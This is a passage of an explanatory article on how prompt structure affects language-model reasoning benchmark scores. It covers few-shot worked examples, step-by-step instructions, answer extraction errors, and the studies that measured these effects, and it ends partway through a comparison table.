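# Few-shot prompting and self-assessed confidence in evaluations of language-model reasoning: what prompt structure can and cannot reveal

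## The parts of an evaluation prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and adds one to the text. To test how well these models reason, researchers use benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers, such as school word problems or science exam questions. The result is usually a single number, the share of problems the model got right.

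An evaluator presents a problem to the model in a prompt, the text that the model is given to continue. The prompt may also contain solved examples, an instruction to reason step by step or to answer at once, and a request that the model rate its own confidence. These additions can change both the answers and the ratings. A score therefore describes the model together with the prompt, and anyone drawing conclusions about the model alone has to know what else the prompt contained.

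### From problem to score

A short example problem is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so each candidate has the form *aba*, which is a multiple of 11 exactly when 2*a* − *b* equals 0 or 11. Every first digit from 1 to 9 allows one middle digit, except 5, which would need 10 or −1. The palindromes are therefore 121, 242, 363, 484, 616, 737, 858 and 979, so the answer is 8. A hasty solver might well answer 9 by assuming that every first digit works.

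An evaluator puts each problem to a model using a template, a fixed wording with a slot for the problem. Templates differ even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares the templates that four public software packages use for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. EleutherAI's package ends its prompt with "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's simple-evals also asks for step-by-step thinking and specifies the format of the last line. Groq's openbench specifies the format of the last line but doesn't ask the model to think step by step, while the template that OpenAI wrote for its gpt-oss models gives the question and asks for a letter. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

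Most current models also use a chat format. Their developers trained them on conversations in which special markers show where a system message (standing instructions), a user's message and the model's reply begin, and software uses a chat template to add these markers to the evaluator's text before the model processes it. The evaluator still chooses whether to send a system message and whether to put solved examples into one long message or present them as an earlier conversation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists misconfigured chat templates among the faults that can alter a model's behaviour without showing clearly in the overall results.

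The next part is sampling, the choice of each token from the model's probabilities. Its main setting is the temperature *T*. A token with raw score *z* has a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens more strongly. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the top token (greedy decoding). The default ranges from 0 to 1 across the packages that Epoch AI compared. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt may produce 8 on one attempt and 9 on the next. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests, so the International Network advises evaluators to run several trials of each problem.

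Answer extraction is the rule or program that finds the final answer in the model's output, which may be a bare number or a page of working. One common rule takes the first number that appears. If the output were "There are 9 possible first digits, but 5 fails, so the answer is 8", this rule would return 9, and the extraction error would look like a reasoning error. A rule that looks for the words "the answer is" would correctly return 8.

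The grader then compares the extracted answer with 8 and records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. With *N* problems and *M* attempts at each, the usual score is the sum of these marks divided by *N* × *M*. Pass@*k* instead counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, and majority voting counts only the most frequent answer to each problem.

Multiple-choice tests allow a shortcut that skips both sampling and extraction. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, had the model write nothing on such tasks. They computed the probability it assigned to each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the highest, in most cases after adjusting for length. On a few datasets they used this ratio instead:

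P(option | question) ÷ P(option | "Answer:")

The division corrects for options that are likely text regardless of the question. If the palindrome problem came with the options 7, 8, 9 and 10, the evaluator would learn which option the model ranks highest but would have no written reasoning to read.

### One problem, six prompts

A worked example is a solved problem placed in the prompt before the test problem; papers also call it a shot, an exemplar or a demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The palindrome problem can take the following forms.

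| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | How many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11? |
| Few-shot, answers only | How many two-digit numbers are multiples of 7? The answer is 13. How many three-digit numbers have three equal digits? The answer is 9. How many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11? |
| Few-shot, with solutions | How many two-digit numbers are multiples of 7? They run from 7 × 2 = 14 to 7 × 14 = 98, which makes 13. The answer is 13. How many three-digit numbers have three equal digits? The digit can be anything from 1 to 9. The answer is 9. How many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11? |
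| Step-by-step | How many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11? Let's think step by step. |
| Answer-at-once | How many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11? Reply with the number only, without any working. |
| With confidence | How many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11? Give your answer, then state from 0 to 100 how confident you are that it is correct. |

A bare zero-shot prompt shows what a model does by default. One model may write out a solution while another gives only a number, so a difference in their scores can come from the form of the reply as much as from the arithmetic.

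Worked examples that give only answers set the format of the reply. A model that continues their pattern will write "The answer is" and a number, which is easy to extract. The evaluator can then count right answers but cannot see how the model reached them. If the reply is 9, the model may have missed the exception at 5, or 9 may have been a likely number after two other small ones. Examples that include solutions prompt the model to write out its steps. An output that assigns one palindrome to each of nine first digits shows where the written count went wrong, but the written steps may not match the computation inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such text as suggesting how a model might have reached its answer, and calls a full account of the underlying computation an open question.

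The step-by-step instruction also produces working, but no example dictates its method or layout, so the evaluator sees the kind of solution the model generates on its own. The answer-at-once prompt is mostly useful for comparison. If an evaluator runs both prompts on the same problems, the difference in accuracy is an estimate of how much the written steps contribute, provided that the model wrote none under the answer-at-once prompt.

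Asking a model to state its confidence lets the evaluator measure calibration as well as accuracy. A single reply of "8, confidence 90" is nearly useless for judging whether the 90 is justified. The evaluator needs many problems to check whether about 90% of the answers with that rating are right. Asking for confidence also changes the prompt, so it may change the model's accuracy.

### How these prompts came into use

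Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt and left the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) unchanged. They drew the examples at random from the task's training set and typically used 10 to 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

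"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" explains that it does not rely on zero-shot prompts because they are "unfairly hard" in some cases. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres cannot know which columns to include, but one example would show them. The paper leaves open whether worked examples teach a model a new task on the spot or help it recognise one from its training data. Its terms "few-shot" and "zero-shot" cover both possibilities and refer only to the number of examples in the prompt.

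Language models did poorly on problems that take several steps when the examples in a few-shot prompt gave only the answers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google inserted a written solution between each example's question and its answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five benchmarks of mathematical word problems. The accuracy of PaLM 540B, Google's largest model at the time, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

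Later that year Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the problem, and an OpenAI model's score on GSM8K rose from 10.4% with a plain zero-shot prompt to 40.7%. With eight worked solutions instead, the model reached 48.7%. Because there were no examples to fix the answer format, they had to prompt the model twice. The first prompt drew out the reasoning, and the second included that reasoning and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Their plain zero-shot baseline put a similar phrase directly after the question, so it was in effect an answer-at-once prompt. Zero-shot prompts also became more practical as developers fine-tuned models on human feedback, which, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), particularly strengthens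 a model's ability to work from instructions alone.

The instruction to reason step by step has become much less necessary since 2024. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer, without being asked. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to become widely known, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. A bare zero-shot prompt is enough to get step-by-step reasoning from such a model, which is why the gpt-oss template can omit the instruction. An instruction to reply with only the number may shorten the visible reply, but the model may still do a long hidden calculation. How much a model reasons now depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting outside the prompt. The International Network asks evaluators to report this setting next to the score.

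### Three readings of a score

Suppose that a model gets 40% of a set of counting problems right under the answer-at-once prompt and 85% under the step-by-step prompt. Both numbers correctly report performance under a particular prompt. Let *s*(*m*, *p*) be the score of model *m* under prompt *p*, with the other settings fixed. Interpreting the numbers this way means claiming nothing beyond *s*(*m*, *p*). That is enough for many purposes, such as choosing between two models for a product that will use one known prompt. Evaluators who want to rank models often hold everything else constant for this reason. For example, Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent and documented settings across models. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) explicitly presents its scores as observed performance, not as measures of competence.

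A safety evaluator, by contrast, tends to want the best performance that any prompt would draw out. If a model could help with a cyberattack when a skilled user asks in the right way, its failure under a plain prompt does not show that it is safe. Searching for better results from a finished model is called elicitation. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, includes under this term prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, the selection of the best of several answers, and access to tools such as a Python interpreter. The evaluator wants the maximum of *s*(*m*, *p*) over a set of permitted prompts and aids. A claim about this maximum means little unless the evaluator says what was permitted, because a prompt that lists the eight palindromes would raise almost any model's score on the palindrome problem, and a model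 with Python can count them by brute force.

No one can try every prompt, so the best score found is at best a lower bound on the true maximum. It may not even be that if the evaluator chose the prompt using the same problems that supply the final score, because some prompts will win by luck. The International Network therefore recommends three separate sets of problems: two to five for first experiments, most of the rest for tuning the prompt, and 20 to 30% that the evaluator leaves untouched until the end.

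The most ambitious reading of a score is that it measures underlying ability. Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, a capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues apply this distinction to language models in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A child may fail a test because she misunderstands the question, and a model may fail one because of the prompt's format or a restriction on its output. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always means the competence is missing. Success is also ambiguous, because a model may have memorized the answer if the problem was in its training data.

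It is less clear what the ability would be. One could say that the model that scored 40% with one prompt and 85% with the other has the ability to solve counting problems, since people also need paper for them, or that it lacks the ability to solve them unaided. Running either prompt again would not settle this, because the two answers differ on what should count as having the ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complained that evaluators had been using the notion of a capability without examining it.

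Two papers make the idea of a capability more precise. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions, whichever benchmark they come from. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) notes that most interesting tasks need several abilities at once, and estimates those abilities jointly from the demands of each task and the pattern of successes and failures. Both approaches require far more than one score. For the palindromes, an evaluator would at least want to vary the divisor, the number of digits and the prompt before concluding that a model has or lacks the ability.

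## What worked examples change

A worked example can change a model's reply in four ways. It shows the format of an answer, so that the model ends with "The answer is 8" instead of a paragraph of discussion. It shows the range of possible answers, such as small whole numbers, or "positive" and "negative" for a film review. If it includes a solution, it supplies a method that may also work on the test problem. It can also distract the model. In the few-shot prompt with solutions for the palindrome problem, one example includes the line "the digit can be anything from 1 to 9" and gives the answer 9. A model that applies this step to the palindromes will count nine first digits and miss the exception at 5.

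All four effects end up in the same accuracy score, although only the method has much to do with reasoning. (Evaluators also use examples to make a model answer at once, or to show it what a confidence rating looks like.)

### Labels and order

The first studies of worked examples mostly used classification tasks, in which a model assigns one of a few labels to a text. Their results were unstable, and *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that the models were biased toward labels that appeared often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. If the last example was a negative review, the model was more likely to call the next review negative.

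*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that changing only the order of the examples could move a model from near the best published scores to the level of random guessing. Larger models had the same problem, and a good order for one model did not carry over to another. An evaluator who gives two models the same examples in the same order may therefore favor one of them by accident. *Order Matters* (2025) found that it was still hard to identify orders that work well in general.

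In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels in the examples have to be correct. They gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples each on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing every label with a random one lowered scores by at most 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a further test on two of the models, prompts whose labels were all wrong still produced much higher scores than prompts with no examples.

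Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, most of the models they tested lost between 3 and 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Examples without any labels were generally no better than a zero-shot prompt. So the examples mainly supplied information about the kind of text and the set of labels, and the models had already learned something about the task in training. The GPT-3 paper had left open whether examples teach a new task or help the model recognize a familiar one, and these results favor the second explanation. But none of the 26 datasets required a written solution, so the results do not show that wrong derivations in worked examples would do equally little harm. A wrong derivation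 in a word problem is a larger error than a wrong label on a film review.

### A marking script that missed right answers

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that a model did clearly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when its prompt included worked solutions than when it was only told to think step by step. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and Mistral's Ministral-8B. It used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 school competition problems). Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison isolates the effect of the examples.

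At first the worked examples seemed to help. Cheng and colleagues used OpenCompass, a public evaluation package whose GSM8K script took the last number in the output as the answer. A model that boxed its answer, as instructed, was marked wrong if any other number followed the box. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, and the script returned 12. The eight worked examples, from Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper, all ended with "So the answer is" and the number. Models that copied this ending put their answer last, so the script extracted it correctly.

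Once the script read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than all the few-shot prompts. This first comparison was unfair because only the zero-shot outputs were scored with the corrected script. Cheng and colleagues then applied the correction to every prompt and tried seven ways of selecting eight examples from the training data, including choosing at random and choosing similar, complex or varied problems. In most cases the examples made no difference or lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, a few selections beat the zero-shot prompt by around 0.2 percentage points, or about three problems. On MATH, nearly all the selections did worse than the zero-shot prompt.

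Under the uncorrected marking script, the few-shot prompt's advantage depended largely on how the answers ended. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the examples with "xxx". Accuracy fell as they masked more, first the question alone and then the solution as well. Examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still brought some benefit, but when that phrase was also masked, accuracy fell to the uncorrected zero-shot level.

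### Whether models use the solutions

Correct marking removes the formatting advantage, but it doesn't show whether the models use the solutions at all. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or overwriting every word. They gave the damaged examples to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. In most settings accuracy hardly fell. The largest model did as well with half of the tokens replaced as with intact examples, and sometimes slightly better.

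Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples and rely on the instruction. They also looked at attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, and found that the 7-billion-parameter model put little weight on the examples while writing its answer. But low attention weights do not prove that the examples had no effect, and two of their other results suggest that they had some. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 problems were wrong both times, so the examples changed the outcome on 183 problems while the total moved by one. Solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, also generally worked better as examples than the standard ones, and six from Qwen2.5-Max raised the 72-billion-parameter model above its zero-shot score on MATH. The quality of the examples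 would not have mattered if the models had ignored them. It seems safer to say that examples affected many individual answers but rarely raised the total.

With corrected marking throughout, worked examples clearly improved the accuracy of some weaker models, namely Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. Size was not the deciding factor, since Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much smaller than the two 7B models, did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models have already absorbed step-by-step solutions in training, while older ones have to take the intermediate steps from the prompt. The weaker models' gains are the best evidence in the study that examples can supply a method, assuming the corrected marking caught every right answer, including any that a weak model left unboxed.

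Their study covers only mathematics, and worked examples can help more in logic. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models eight worked examples from ProverQA, a benchmark of logic problems that take several steps of deduction. On the hard problems, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 59.3% to 75.2%, although the same model had gained almost nothing from examples on school mathematics. The scores alone don't show whether the examples taught the model how to chain the deductions or introduced it to the conventions of an unfamiliar test.

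### Reasoning models

Worked solutions look least useful for a model that has learned to write long reasoning on its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's performance, though they gave no figures. They recommended describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. Training may explain the drop in performance. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error. It received each question on its own in a fixed template and earned rewards for a correct final answer in the right format, so it never had to work from examples.

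The word "consistently" is too strong, because examples help on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had R1 sort about 550 Amazon reviews into five classes, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". Its accuracy was 76.8% without examples, 81.1% with five, 91.3% with 30 and 82.6% with 50. The peak at 30 may be partly luck, but every few-shot prompt beat the zero-shot prompt. The examples contained only labels, with no reasoning. The people who labelled the reviews chose where "positive" ends and "strongly positive" begins, so a reasoning model can't work out that line by thinking harder about one review, but examples can show it what the evaluator means.

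Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples lowered the scores of all five models they tested, even when the solutions were R1's own long reasoning. This happened on both GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition, and more examples lowered scores further. Their paper, *From Harm to Help*, tested one possible explanation for R1's difficulty with examples, that the usual ones are too crude because people wrote them for the models of 2022. For each test problem, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested three Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters and two distilled models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

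| Worked examples | Change in accuracy on AIME 2025 | Change in accuracy on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down about 6 to 16 points | down 1 to 5 points |
| 3 | down by up to 35 points | down 4 to 8 points |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a fall of 6 points is about two problems and a fall of 35 points is more than ten. The style of the examples is very unlikely to explain the falls, because the distilled models were trained on the same kind of text.

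Wang and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, semantic misguidance, the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from its solution. One of their examples split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The test problem asked about numbers made from the same digits and divisible by 22. The model reused the split and wrote that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. This is true if each digit appears once, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a misapplied shortcut. The two sums total 36, so their difference is even. The difference must also be a multiple of 11 and cannot exceed 16, so it is 0. The model's mistake was to leave out this argument and the separate requirement that the last digit be even.

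In the other mechanism, the model fails to transfer a strategy from the worked example. One test problem involved selecting chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The worked example listed the patterns that a similar rule forbids, and that would have been the right approach here too. The model made no such list and instead solved an easier problem in which no two chosen chairs may be next to each other. Cases like these show that both failures occur, but not how much of the overall loss each one causes.

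Wang and colleagues had the model write its reasoning with one example in the prompt, then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and the reasoning alone. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but still below the zero-shot score. This suggests that some of the harm arises at the answering stage and the rest is already in the reasoning.

In their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), the model first compares the two questions, then extracts strategies from the example that might carry over, and finally solves the test problem using only those notes, without seeing the example. An extended version, I2S+, adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning. Both beat the plain zero-shot prompt on AIME 2025 (accuracies in % below). The last two columns show methods that use no examples: Self-Refine, in which the model revises its own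 draft, and a majority vote over 32 attempts.

| Model | Zero-shot | I2S | I2S+ | Self-Refine | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

On AIME, the majority vote did slightly better than I2S+ with all three models, so much of the benefit could come from the additional computation rather than the examples. The evidence for the examples is slightly stronger on GPQA Diamond, where I2S+ scored 3 to 4 points higher than the zero-shot prompt and beat the majority vote with two of the three models.

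### Correct examples that distract

Worked examples can also distract models that are not reasoning models. Qiu and colleagues altered worked examples while keeping them correct. For ProverQA, they added irrelevant facts to the example problem and shuffled its premises, but left the reasoning, the answer and the test problems unchanged. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hard problems, averaged over five runs.

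| Model | No examples | 8 original examples | 8 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Qiu and colleagues report that smaller models lose more accuracy when the examples are altered. This holds in all four families on the medium problems, where Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, lost 4.8 points and the 70-billion version lost 1.2. The pattern is less consistent on the hard problems, where the two Llama models lost nearly the same number of points and the smaller Gemma lost less than the larger one. The newer models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, lost less than 2 points at any size. For five of the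 eight models, the altered examples were still better than none. For Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, even the original examples lowered accuracy on the hard problems.

The harm was far greater in a simpler task. Qiu and colleagues changed examples from SST-2, a set of short film reviews, so that their sentiment flipped, typically by adding a negation, and corrected the labels to match. With 32 such examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Replacing the reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy only mildly. The model probably learned from the altered examples that familiar phrasing has a reversed meaning, and applied this to ordinary reviews.

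The position of the altered examples also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 28 of the 32 examples altered, Llama-2-7B did worst when the altered ones came last, consistent with the bias towards recent examples that *Calibrate Before Use* described. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first. Lu and colleagues likewise found in 2021 that an order that works well for one model does not reliably work well for another.

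The length of examples can also do harm. The reasoning in Wang and colleagues' prompts averaged about 6,100 tokens per example on AIME 2025, so three examples added about 18,000 tokens. Their results therefore do not separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested Ministral-3-8B on MATH500, a selection of problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved 87.5% of the problems with an instruction to work step by step. Accuracy fell to 68.1% with three worked solutions, in prompts averaging about 3,900 tokens, and to 26.5% with three longer solutions to harder problems, in prompts of about 11,100 tokens. With just one of the longer solutions, the prompt was 3,800 tokens and accuracy was 68.5%.

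Ministral's accuracy fell to 26.5% with the 11,100-token prompt mainly because the model answered the wrong question. In 64.3% of its replies, it gave the answer to one of the worked examples instead of the test problem, compared with about 15% with the shorter prompts. Of the remaining replies, roughly 74% were right with the longest prompt and 80% with the shorter ones. An evaluator who saw only the overall accuracy could easily have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

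Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with examples known to be good. They rewrote MATH500 problems into new ones that needed the same solution process, and gave each rewritten problem, with its solution, as the example for its original. One short example raised accuracy substantially. They then made the prompt longer, either by repeating the same example or by adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose slightly further at first, then eventually fell below the level with no examples. This happened even when the prompt contained only copies of the ideal example, so length alone was enough to cancel the example's benefit.

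### Better reasoning or better formatting

A rise in accuracy can mean that the model solves more problems, that the marking script recognises more of its right answers, or both. Let *r* be the share of problems that the model solves and *e* the share of those right answers that the script recognises. If the script never marks a wrong answer as right, the score is *r* × *e*. When examples move these values from *r*₀ and *e*₀ to *r*₁ and *e*₁, the gain is

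*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)*e*₁ + *r*₀(*e*₁ − *e*₀).

The first term on the right is the gain from solving more problems, and the second is the gain from formatting.

Zhang and colleagues provide the numbers for one such calculation. They had a model draw short written advice from its own practice attempts, then added that advice to its prompt. The advice raised Gemma-4-E4B's score on MATH500 from 67.7% to 73.8%, but the model often failed to box its answers. When a second model extracted the final answers from the replies that had scored zero, the scores became 91.1% without the advice and 92.6% with it. If these are the true shares of solved problems, *e* rose from about 0.74 to 0.80, and about 1.2 of the 6.1 points gained came from solving more problems and 4.9 from formatting.

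Under the strict marking, the same model scored 77.9% with three worked examples and 67.7% with the plain step-by-step prompt. This ten-point difference is no evidence that the examples improved the model's mathematical reasoning, because the plain prompt reached 91.1% with better extraction. Cheng and colleagues had found the same kind of error more than a year earlier, in different software and with different models.

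A few-shot gain is evidence of better reasoning only if it remains when the marking accepts a clearly stated answer in any format and the zero-shot prompt also asks for written steps. Without that request, the examples may have helped merely by getting the model to write out its working. The gain should also shrink when the evaluator scrambles the worked solutions but leaves their final lines intact. If it does not, the model was not using the method they showed. The improvement that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B meets the first two conditions, as far as their corrected marking can be trusted. They ran the scrambling test only on Qwen2.5 models, so we don't know whether the Llama-2-7B improvement would shrink.

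A gain that passes all these checks still depends on what the examples revealed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten problems showed the model how to solve each test problem. Success with this help shows that the model can follow a method and adapt it to new numbers, which is a real ability but a lesser one than finding the method.

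## What step-by-step instructions change

The instruction "Let's think step by step" makes the model more likely to write intermediate steps before its answer but, unlike a worked solution, doesn't show it a method. Whether the instruction raises accuracy depends on the problem and on whether the model would have written the steps anyway.

### Why written steps can help

Computing (17 × 24 − 138) ÷ 6 takes three operations, and each after the first needs the previous result. The product is 408, subtracting 138 leaves 270, and dividing by 6 gives 45.

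If the prompt asks for the answer at once, the model has to write 45 first. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that choose each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Information only moves up the stack within one pass, so the model has to compute the product in the lower layers, the difference above them and the quotient near the top. If the stack has too few layers for these steps, or if training never set up the layers to do them in this order, the model will output a number that merely looks plausible.

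Under a step-by-step prompt, the model can write "17 × 24 = 408" first. The 408 is then part of the input to the first layer on the next pass, so the model only has to subtract 138 from it. The result, 270, becomes available to later steps in the same way. In a model with *L* layers, the longest chain of dependent computations before the first written token is *L* layers long. After *n* tokens of working, it can be up to (*n* + 1) × *L*. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same effect as splitting a problem into steps so small that none of them requires reasoning.

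Written steps also carry errors forward. If the model writes 17 × 24 = 414, correct arithmetic from there leads to a wrong answer, 46. And the steps have to come before the answer. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave two models a problem about the amount of water in a mixture of fruit drinks, with no instructions. Mathstral-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, worked through the quantities and reached the correct answer, 15 liters. Llama-3.1-8B began its reply with "16 liters", then calculated the correct total of 15, but kept going and ended by repeating the wrong answer.

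### Gains in mathematics and symbolic logic

If written steps help by allowing longer chains of computation, they should help most on problems solved by chains of exact operations. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found this pattern in models from before reasoning models became common. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct-answer prompts, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with written steps.

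They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset, and checked that the models answered early under the direct prompt. A marking error like the one Cheng and colleagues found in GSM8K results is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, which reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. The two prompts gave nearly the same accuracy on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Exceptions included StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps, and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries.

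On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step instructions came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. An equals sign is a crude marker, but it usually means that something has to be calculated.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, which turns a problem into equations or logical formulas, from execution, which solves them. Written steps mostly improved execution, and a conventional solver program executed the models' plans even better. A gain on a mathematics benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a model can find the right approach, since much of the gain comes from more reliable calculation. Written steps also use more computation, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give the direct prompt the same amount, for example by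 combining the answers to several prompts.

### Models that already reason

A step-by-step instruction can only add steps that the model would otherwise leave out. Pushkin and colleagues measured this on GSM8K by placing "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply, which also stops the model from opening with an answer. Llama-3.1-8B gained 14.1 points over its score with the problem alone. Mathstral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.3 points each, probably because both tend to write out their steps without the instruction.

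Most recent tests found that step-by-step instructions gave reasoning models almost no gain. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, using the same extraction rule throughout. Their direct prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. The step-by-step prompt raised the average score of eight models without a reasoning mode by 4.4 points. More elaborate techniques, such as asking for a plan first, did not do significantly better. For four reasoning models, the step-by-step instruction made no measurable difference.

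Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems at four temperatures. They report that the plain prompt works best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt at the extremes. But they ran each problem only once per setting, and the largest difference between the two prompts at any temperature was three problems. Across all four temperatures, Grok solved 87 of 156 with the plain prompt and 85 with the step-by-step prompt, so the data are consistent with no effect. Salah and Muneer cite an earlier study by Meincke and colleagues that also found minimal benefit from step-by-step prompting for reasoning models.

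*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found mixed results from step-by-step prompting on clinical reasoning tasks. OpenAI's o3 lost half a point, DeepSeek's R1 gained 5 points, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, gained 7.8. The test had only 40 items, so R1's gain is about two items.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven small reasoning models, five of them DeepSeek's distilled models, on six mathematics benchmarks. Each prompt contained the problem alone, the problem with "Let's think step by step", or the problem with five worked solutions. They report that adding the instruction or the worked solutions improved accuracy in 72% of cases, sometimes severalfold. The table compares some of their results for the instruction alone with those of the other studies.

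| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy without the instruction (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
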